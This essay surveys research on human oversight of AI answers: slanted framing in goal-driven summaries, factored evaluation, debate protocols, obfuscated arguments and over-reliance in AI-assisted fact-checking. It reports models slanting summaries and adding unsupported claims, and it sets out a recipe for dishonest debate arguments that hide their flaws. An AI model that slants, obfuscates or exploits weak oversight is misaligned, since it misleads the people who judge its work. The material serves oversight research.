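An answer can include every important fact, without misstating their order, and still favour one side through emphasis. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured this in 160 invented scenarios about decisions such as choosing a pension fund or accepting a change at work. Each scenario has six true facts, three for the choice and three against. Twelve models or model versions summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The instructions never asked the models to mislead.

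In one scenario, a family is considering an insurance plan under which it could have to pay up to $8,900 a year. A neutral summary states the figure and warns that costs could be unpredictable. A summary written to increase enrolment calls it "just $8,900". It also describes the plan's lack of coverage for most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net". Both summaries mention all six facts, so both are complete. The enrolment summary also says that the network restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the facts supports. A claim-by-claim check should catch that addition, but it would miss the effect of the word "just".

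The researchers measured five kinds of change between the neutral and goal-driven summaries:

- whether the summary kept more of the favourable facts than the unfavourable ones
- how much of the text it gave to each side
- whether favourable facts came first
- whether it dropped numbers
- whether the wording made the favoured choice look better

Models rarely dropped facts. Neutral summaries included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts, and goal-driven summaries included 98.5%. But all 12 models put favourable facts earlier in goal-driven summaries, and the change was statistically clear for 11. On average, goal-driven summaries put the favourable fact first in about one more of the nine possible pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable fact than neutral summaries did.

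Every model's wording also shifted towards the institution's goal. On average, the shift was equivalent to changing about one in five mentions of a fact from neutral to favourable. The shift was smallest for GPT-5.4 Mini and about twice as large for DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more neutral.

The researchers used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the wording, and its judgments agreed with a manual check on 79 of 100 examples. To test whether people found the summaries misleading, they had two annotators compare 50 pairs without knowing which summary was goal-driven. The annotators could see all six facts. They picked the goal-driven summary as the one that gave too favourable an impression in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the greatest measured distortion, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the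 least.

The measurements therefore track something people notice. But even for the most distorted pairs, people didn't pick the goal-driven summary in 44% of judgments. An overseer will also often have neither a neutral version nor a full list of facts to compare the summary with.

Other research suggests that changes like these affect people's decisions. Giannouris and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on framing effects, where people choose differently when the same options are described differently. In its best-known example, most people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die, most preferred the gamble. Giannouris and colleagues also cite evidence that the order of arguments affects how important they seem, and that AI-written summaries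 can change people's decisions.

Splitting an output into claims may protect an overseer from slanted order and wording. A judge who reads the whole output sees the favourable facts first, in favourable wording, and may be persuaded by them. A plain list of claims in random order removes both influences. The two insurance summaries would produce almost the same list, and a family deciding from either list would see the $8,900 without the "just". The list could help them decide, even though they couldn't tell from it that the original summary was slanted. None of these studies tested this with people. Reordering the hospital's list also wouldn't restore the missing false-alarm rate.

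### Can an overseer split these faults too?

A defender of splitting can argue that evaluators should replace a bad list of parts with a better one, since omission, order and emphasis can also be broken into parts. To catch omissions, evaluators can list the facts a good answer must contain. The hospital specialists' list of eight facts works well on the corrected answer, which has perfect precision but covers only five of them, so it gets 0.625 for completeness. The list also shows which three facts are missing, so the doctor on the purchasing committee would know what to ask about.

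It works because the specialists already knew that false alarms matter. If the doctor had written the list herself, she might have included only the price, the speed and the number of cases the test finds, and the answer would have passed. The fault-tree experiments suggest that she would then have worried too little about anything missing from her list.

Even knowledgeable people may disagree about what belongs on the list. Wan and colleagues asked three annotators whether the facts their system had labelled critical really were important for understanding an issue. The annotators' agreement score was only 0.541, compared with 0.947 when they judged which side of an issue an agent had taken. A long list avoids the disagreement by including everything, but it leads to answers being rejected for harmless gaps, as seems to have happened with the ASQA answers when the reference was split. A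 short list of vital facts is more practical if its writers can agree on what is vital.

Someone without expert knowledge can look for missing facts in other documents. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps detect misleading news by collecting similar articles from the previous few days. A language model compares passages from them with the article being checked and suggests what it left out and why. This improved the accuracy of existing detectors by an average of 5.3%. The approach depends on another source having reported the missing fact. If the doctor compared the hospital answer only with brochures from companies that sell the test, she might never see a false-alarm rate.

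Checking the relations between claims works for time order if the overseer has a reliable account of what happened when. It is harder to apply to the hospital's survival figures. The obvious relation between sentences 5 and 6 is that patients diagnosed through screening were more likely to be alive after five years, and that is true. The reader infers the false claim that screening made the difference, which neither sentence states.

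She could borrow Li and colleagues' method and write down what the answer has led her to believe. The doctor's list might read:

- A positive result usually means that the patient has the disease.
- Testing everyone over 50 will prevent deaths.

She can check these claims like any others. The false-alarm rate and how common the disease is together show that the first is wrong. A search for trials shows that nobody has demonstrated the second. Writing this list takes no expertise, and the doctor may do it better than her colleague with screening experience, because she is the one the answer misled. But she has to read the whole answer first, since her impression comes from all of it. She also needs a source other than the answer to check what she wrote.

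Checking for slant requires different knowledge. The JANUS researchers could measure it because they had every relevant fact, knew which side each fact favoured and knew what the institution wanted. An overseer who knows that a vendor set up the AI could ask another system for a neutral summary of the same facts and compare the two. She could also ask for a fairer summary from the start. When Giannouris and colleagues told two small models not to soften or exaggerate any fact, the shift in wording fell by nearly two-thirds.

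## Arguments that fail between the steps

The doctor on the purchasing committee had read all ten sentences of the hospital's screening answer, so she could write down what it had led her to believe. Nobody can do that for an argument too long to read. Factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step, has been proposed for such arguments. If people can judge every step on its own, they can oversee an argument of any length by recruiting more judges.

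Checking an argument step by step works only if a judge can assess each step without knowing the rest of the argument, and if every argument for a false conclusion contains a step that looks wrong to the judge.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested factored evaluation on reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Each claim had to be clearly true or clearly false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotes from the review to support each one. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

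Each argument formed a tree, which came in three sizes. The smallest was the claim alone. A one-level tree added quotes for and against the claim. A two-level tree placed subclaims between the claim and the quotes.

Each judgment covered a single step. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. The supporting quotes for a step could total at most 200 characters, taken from reviews that could be 5,000 characters long.

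Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. The two-level trees had 4.2 steps on average, with at least four judges per step. A tree passed only if every step passed.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
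|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| One step of a one-level tree | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a two-level tree | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With two-level trees, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so rejecting true ones is the right kind of error to make. Still, 14 out of 24 is a high error rate for arguments with about four steps.

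These figures also overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the judgments. The settings were which judge's estimate to use for a step, from the most sceptical to the most trusting, and how high that estimate had to be for the step to pass. With the best settings, even judgments based on the claim alone reached an accuracy of 0.55, although judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. Three other settings that Ought reports for the trees gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55.

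The best setting for two-level trees took almost the lowest of the judges' estimates for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. In practice, one very sceptical judge could get a whole tree rejected. This worked because judges tended to believe the steps, giving most of them an average estimate above 50% even when the claim was false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

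Recall would probably be even lower for longer arguments. If judges accept each sound step 81% of the time, independently, they accept about 41% of sound arguments with 4.2 steps, which is close to the recall observed here. At the same rate, they would accept almost no sound arguments with 50 steps. To accept half of those, they would have to accept 98.6% of sound steps.

### What one step leaves out

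Ought examined the errors under one setting, in which judges accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic view of history, not its political statement.

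The flaw in that argument is the inference from the subclaims to the claim. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and no sentence in it mentions what the argument lacks.

Other quotes changed their meaning out of context. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, came with quotes in which the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. No short quote made this clear, though other remarks in the review did, such as one that an activist had finished college.

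In the typical case Ought describes, a quote makes a false claim look more than 60% likely, while the whole review makes it look less than 10% likely. Suppose the review contains four hints in different paragraphs, each of which halves the odds that the claim is true. Someone who starts at 60% and reads all four hints ends at about 9%. If the rebuttal has room for only one hint, the judge ends at 43%, and the step would pass under the best setting.

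True claims had the same problem. Half of the wrong rejections involved ambiguous or indirect evidence. A review might describe the scenes that make a film avant-garde for two paragraphs without using the word. In one review, a paragraph lists the miseries of the heroine's week, including a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable.

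Some of these errors may be in the answer key. Ought later decided that three of the nine "false" claims weren't necessarily false, and that the truth of five of the 12 rejected "true" claims was ambiguous.

The biggest gap in the experiment is that no group of judges read the full review or saw a whole tree at once. Only the experts read the reviews, and Ought treated their view as correct. Judges did somewhat better with one step of an argument than with no argument, but the experiment didn't test whether the same judges would have done better or worse with all the steps in front of them. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and the trees, and chose claims that suited two-level trees.

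Ought planned further experiments with larger trees and with rebuttals written as claims instead of quotes. The only commenter on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), a post announcing the results, called the results not very conclusive and asked what became of the planned experiments.

### Jurors and their stories

Research on juries suggests how people judge when they hear all the evidence. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied mock jurors who had to decide whether a man who had stabbed another in a fight was guilty of murder. The jurors arranged the evidence into a story about what the two men had wanted and done, rather than weighing each item and adding up the results. They filled the gaps with their own assumptions and chose the verdict that best fitted the story. Jurors who reached different verdicts had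 built different stories from the same testimony.

In a 1988 experiment, Pennington and Hastie changed only the order of the evidence. Story order followed the supposed sequence of events, and witness order followed the testimony at the original trial. The table shows how many people voted guilty.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
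| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Nobody knows the correct verdict, but everyone had the same evidence, so we can still learn something about accuracy from the experiment. If the man was guilty, 69% of the people in the bottom-left group were wrong. If he wasn't, 78% of those in the top-right group were wrong. Either way, order alone was enough to lead most of one group to the wrong verdict.

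Building a story should help when the meaning of one piece depends on another, as it did with the "kids" and "brats". It can also expose a gap, because a juror who tries to explain a stabbing will want to know where the knife came from, which an isolated judge has no reason to ask.

A story misleads when it is so tidy that people fill its gaps without noticing. The hospital answer is that tidy, moving naturally from a disease with no early symptoms to a quick test, an early diagnosis and a longer life. The other explanation, that screening only makes the diagnosis earlier without lengthening life, is less satisfying.

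When both sides presented their evidence in the same kind of order, the rates of guilty votes were similar, at 59% and 63%. An overseer might therefore protect herself by having someone tell the rival story equally well before she decides.

### Can people divide hard problems at all?

A broader objection to factored evaluation is that most intellectual work doesn't divide cleanly into parts. Ten engineers designing a device have to explain things to one another constantly, because the best fix for a fault in a laser may be a different algorithm. If a hundred engineers had a tenth of the time each, nobody would understand enough of the device to notice such a fix. Similarly, a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows the law may together write a worse contract than an owner who knew both.

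Critics also cite an experiment in which people solved programming puzzles in relay. Each person worked for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it on. One participant reported that people spent their time trying to understand the notes and repeated one another's work, until someone ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone.

Defenders of splitting reply that companies keep hiring, which would be odd if dividing work never helped. Critics answer that a company can succeed while a few people each understand a large part of the problem, which factored evaluation rules out. Defenders also argue that turns of a few minutes are too short. Before anyone ran the relay, one defender predicted that ten-minute turns would fail on a hard puzzle because explaining things to other people is slow, but would have been more hopeful about half an hour.

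Defenders also expect AI systems to divide work better than people do, because copies of one system wouldn't compete for promotion and could all use a method of working together that one copy learned. But if each worker passes on whatever seems most convincing, a persuasive mistake can spread further than a correct but less convincing answer, even when every worker is trying to help.

Neither side can settle this by collecting examples. The critics accept that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But they argue that a general method of overseeing AI has to divide every problem it is applied to, and that one problem that can't be divided could be enough to spoil the result.

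For oversight, the best reply is that the AI can split the argument into steps for the judge. Proving something is much harder than checking a step of the proof. A proof in advanced algebra might contain the step *x*² + *x* + 1 = (*x* + ½)² + ¾, which anyone who remembers school algebra can check without knowing what the proof is about. The judge then only needs to check the steps, but she depends on a split chosen by the system she is trying to oversee.

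### Flawed arguments with no visible flaw

AI debate is a proposal for keeping that system honest. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which is right. In the recursive version, one debater breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle. In a debate about the hospital answer, an opponent could challenge the "therefore" in sentence 10, then the assumption that longer survival after diagnosis means later death, and the judge would have to settle only that assumption.

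In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried out debate with human debaters, often on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could make true claims that together implied something misleading, which left the opponent no false claim to challenge. To address this, they added a question to each round about which answer the claims really support. Ought's judges faced much the same question when they saw a main claim with its subclaims, and the example of the film banned in China shows that people can still get it wrong.

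Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for a worse problem, the obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the flaw. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but finding them is extremely hard.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number has no prime factors smaller than itself. He splits the claim into two parts, that there are none below some value and none above it. His opponent knows that at least one half is false but not which one. She picks a half, he splits it again, and they repeat this. If only one piece is false after 20 rounds of halving, she has about a one in a million chance of reaching it. Otherwise, the judge ends up checking a range that contains no factors.

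Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the opponent could explain why searching for factors is so much harder than running the test. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could see no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. They give a recipe for the dishonest kind:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
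2. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer if the judge accepted it.
3. Argue for it, and repeat many times.

If a debater defends a wrong answer with ten subclaims that each have an even chance of being true, about five of them will be false on average. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. But the debater doesn't know which ones are false, and the opponent may not know either.

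A judge who refuses to believe any long argument in which every step must hold may also reject honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments. Each had about 30 points with less than half of it expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a point to favour the honest side. If a full argument had 60 points and the judge were 99% sure of each, with independent doubts, the chance that all of them were right would be only 55%.

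Experts often know things for reasons they can't turn into steps for a layperson. A physicist with years of experience with similar problems may see at once that an answer is wrong, but that experience may not help her find the error in an argument built in an entirely different way.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a person's judgment decides the outcome. The prover earns points for correctly predicting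 which way the estimator was wrong, and later rounds are worth more points.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find either, and the estimator can still say that the main claim is probably false.

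The estimator could abuse this by doubting everything. An honest prover can defend itself only if modest doubts about the subclaims don't destroy the conclusion, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Suppose the probability of error on each subclaim is at most *ε*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

for every value of *ε*, even if errors on different subclaims tend to occur together.

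Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Errors have to affect a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, to overturn the majority. If someone picks a quarter of the supportive studies at random to be wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to be overturned, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with 100 steps is far more fragile. A single error breaks it, and if the error is placed at random, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 100.

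The main theorem has two parts. Suppose that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and can split the problem in a stable way. In a debate with *d* levels of splitting, it then earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Now suppose that a prover, honest or not, gives the right answer to a share *c* of questions. Some estimator, using more computation than the prover but not unmanageably more, can hold its average earnings to

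*c* / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is an error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. Wrong answers therefore earn almost nothing, even if the prover hides its flaws and uses unstable arguments. Stability matters only for letting honest provers win.

The guarantee gets weaker as arguments become more fragile. With two levels and a *ρ* of 4, the honest prover's minimum advantage is 1/64. With a *ρ* of 100, it is one in a million, and detecting such a small advantage during training would take an enormous number of debates.

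The theorem also assumes that the person's final judgments are correct and that both AIs have similar knowledge, so that the prover can't detect a flaw that the estimator can't. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

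Barnes doubts that the protocol solves the original problem. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the protocol, she praises the technical work but says it doesn't handle her original examples. She had asked how to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both. However, she allows that her human debaters might have found sturdier arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

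*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a company might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. This plan needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and the one it relies on works only if the stability assumption holds.

### Why long chains resist spot checks

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes the importance of stability easier to see. The second debater can show that the argument depends too heavily on single subclaims, in which case the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

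In one example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 are correct and support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are bad. A checker who looks at ten of the 66 at random has a 96% chance of finding a bad one. But if the debater says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to make it false. A checker who looks at ten of those 50 might find the bad paper only 20% of the time.

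This saves a lot of checking in deep arguments. With five levels and 99 subclaims at each split, a full check would cover about 9.5 billion final points. If *ρ* is 4 at every level, a single random path reaches a false point at least once in 4⁵, or 1,024, attempts on average. The second debater needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false. The guarantee also holds for each question, while the earlier protocol protects against false answers only on average over many questions.

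Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask people questions. If every step in an argument must hold, the number of checks grows with the full size of the argument, however the steps are chosen. A long chain of reasoning in ordinary language therefore remains very hard to oversee by sampling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for the mathematical parts, since it can check every step, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

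An overseer can apply the same idea without a formal protocol by asking whether the conclusion would collapse if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong. If it would, she should be suspicious. But counting pieces of evidence isn't enough. The ten safety papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example seem to make a strong argument but could all fail together. Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is an open question whether human judges can tell when pieces of evidence are truly independent.

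### What happened when people tried debate

Early attempts to train AI systems in prover-estimator debate have gone badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to debate multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50% even though it could see the passage.

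These results are weak evidence against the protocol itself, because the models were tiny by current standards (1 to 8 billion parameters), the debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not plant any hidden flaws. They also say that their results don't refute the theory. The drifting subclaims do show that verdicts on the parts matter only if the parts bear on the whole, which the theorem assumes.

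*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. It notes that, when judging by final answers, a judge who spots a bad step can't conclude that the answer is wrong, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right one. The judge may then have to solve the problem alone, which is much harder than recognising one mistake.

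The largest recent experiment with people used whole debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

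Hearing both sides may have helped these judges the way a well-ordered rival story helped the mock jurors. But each side had only three short turns, which left no long chain of steps in which to hide an error, so the experiment provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments. AISI has asked researchers to run prover-estimator debate with human participants and to test how small changes in the inputs affect the outcome.

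Barnes would like such experiments to use well-trained judges who study each case closely, and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline. The judges in the debate experiment are far from that standard. Even the best method of pooling several people's votes, a weighted one, was right only 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

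## When an AI supplies the breakdown to a human checker

Few overseers have time to split an answer into claims by hand, so an AI can extract the claims, find evidence for each one and propose verdicts before a person makes the final decision. This saves work, but it may lead the person to make the same errors as the AI, and splitting helps least when errors are shared.

Suppose an AI checks the hospital's screening answer for the doctor on the purchasing committee. It lists the ten claims and labels the $40 price "supported" based on an out-of-date price list. The doctor might have looked up the price herself if she had seen only the claim, but she may just agree when she also sees a verdict and a tidy explanation. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong and so doing worse than without it.

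### Ten groups of fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

The researchers trained a Gemini model to check a sentence in five steps:

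1. Split the sentence into factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Copy out the most relevant quotes.
4. Explain what the evidence shows about each claim, and give the claim a verdict.
5. Call the sentence accurate only if every claim passes.

They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave this verdict.

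The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers with no training in fact-checking, who did their own research, were right 75.1% of the time on average. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of the workers was right on 71.3%. Using the workers' votes for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

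Jain and colleagues then looked for the best way to help people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. One group worked without help, and nine others each saw a different selection of the AI's work. The groups had about 72 people on average. The table gives individuals' average accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the ten groups.

| What people saw | All sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
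|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the claims with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | – | – |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Accuracy without help is 69.3% in one of the study's captions but 67.3% in its statistical results. The separate figures for right and wrong verdicts also fit 67.3%.

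Search results with selected quotes were the only display that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the claims with reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but made people much less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them several times that the AI could be mistaken. These two effects nearly cancelled out.

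People were also more likely to make the same errors as the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. People working alone misjudged 28.7% of the sentences that the AI got right and 38.5% of those it got wrong, so some sentences were probably hard for both. Of the sentences that the AI got wrong, people misjudged about 55% when they saw its reasoning and verdicts, and 36% when they saw only the quotes and search results.

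Showing the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an overall verdict and a confidence score did significantly worse than the unassisted group, even though every score on these sentences was 62% or lower. The two opposing fact-checks did not cause over-reliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right either. They contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so some people may have ignored them.

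The benefit of the quotes is less certain than it looks. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same unassisted group. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one difference this large would be about 19%.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of splitting a sentence into claims. The list of claims always came with the AI's explanation of whether each claim was accurate, so any harm could have come from the explanations rather than the list. To separate the two, researchers would need to give one group the claims and quotes without explanations, and another group the same quotes with the sentence left whole. Longer answers would make a better test, because a single sentence usually contains only a few claims.

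### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues again showed the search results and quotes, this time to enough people to take a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 unsure sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, or about 70 fewer errors in 1,918 sentences.

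Some of this gain probably came from practice. The repeat was open to everyone who had taken part in earlier rounds, and people working without help averaged 75.1% on the full set of sentences in the first round and 82.7% in a later one. In that later round, the quotes no longer made a clear difference to these practised workers. On the unsure sentences, the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

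When the practised workers judged the unsure sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. So practice could explain about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% that the researchers had seen with the quotes. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

Sending only unsure cases to people also means that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the combined method still made about 167 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where the AI was confident. An overseer who relies on this method should therefore also check some of the sentences where the AI is confident, preferably before seeing its verdicts.

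People still over-relied on the AI when offered more money for accuracy. In a separate test, the researchers doubled people's hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. Every display also made people slower, including the quotes, which may have improved accuracy. Search results alone slowed people most.

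### Faster checking that catches fewer errors

An AI explanation can save people a lot of time when they would otherwise have to read a whole document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check AI answers about three news articles on protecting threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of the correct answers with plausible false ones, so that 30% were wrong on average.

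One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The table shows what the study's averages imply for a batch of 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong.

| What people saw | Time for 100 answers | Wrong answers caught (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 76 minutes | 22 | 6 |
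| Three paragraphs | 55 minutes | 24 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 42 minutes | 12 | 1 |

This difference is much smaller in overall accuracy, which was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. These figures did not differ significantly. People who read explanations made up for many of their missed errors by rejecting almost no right answers. An overseer whose job is to catch errors would do much worse with the explanations.

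With the paragraphs, people took about a quarter less time and caught no fewer errors, but they rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. When an answer summarised or listed several things, people tended to be most accurate with the full article.

This experiment probably exaggerates the harm from explanations. Irons and colleagues asked the AI to justify every answer, including the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The AI sometimes argued against a false answer despite its instructions, and an AI asked to check the answers would presumably have done so more often. Still, the DeepMind model was meant to reach the right verdict, and its explanations misled people when its verdict was wrong.

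Explanations also made people trust the AI that had written the answers more. People who saw explanations rated its trustworthiness at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, even though they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

The same trade-off appeared in an early study of ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge claims that people had written to be hard to verify. The workers were right 59% of the time without help, 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, and 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages.

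ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. On those claims, people were right 35% of the time with its explanation, 49% without help and 54% with the passages. With both the explanation and the passages, they were right 43% of the time and took even longer than with the passages alone. Adding the passages therefore did little to stop the explanation from misleading people, although each group had only 16 members, so small differences mean little.

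Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. When its ordinary verdict was wrong, people who saw both arguments were right 56% of the time. But when that verdict was right, their accuracy was 73%, compared with 87% for people who saw the ordinary explanation. The opposing fact-checks in the DeepMind experiment had a similar drawback.

### Highlighting the facts behind each step

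Highlighting is a lighter way to break down an answer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI models colour the important facts in a question and use the same colours where those facts appeared in the answer's reasoning. In principle, this helps a reader trace each step back to the information it uses.

The researchers asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with up to two minutes for each. Some students saw highlighted answers, and the others saw the same answers without highlights. Half of the answers were correct.

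| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut the time students took by about a quarter, but students caught far fewer errors. A highlight shows that a step mentions a fact from the question, but the step may still use that fact incorrectly. The students' scores varied so much that the small gain on right answers could easily be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the loss on wrong answers.

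Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more than half the time, so highlights could still improve accuracy overall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right. At the rates in the table, people would judge about 815 answers correctly with highlights and 782 without. But they would catch only 55 of the 100 wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72 without, so oversight would be worse even though overall accuracy improved. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 75% of the time.

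A company testing a new display should therefore measure both people's overall accuracy and the share of wrong AI answers they catch. Otherwise it might adopt a display that mainly encourages people to agree with an AI that is usually right.

### Sources, contradictions and a counterexample

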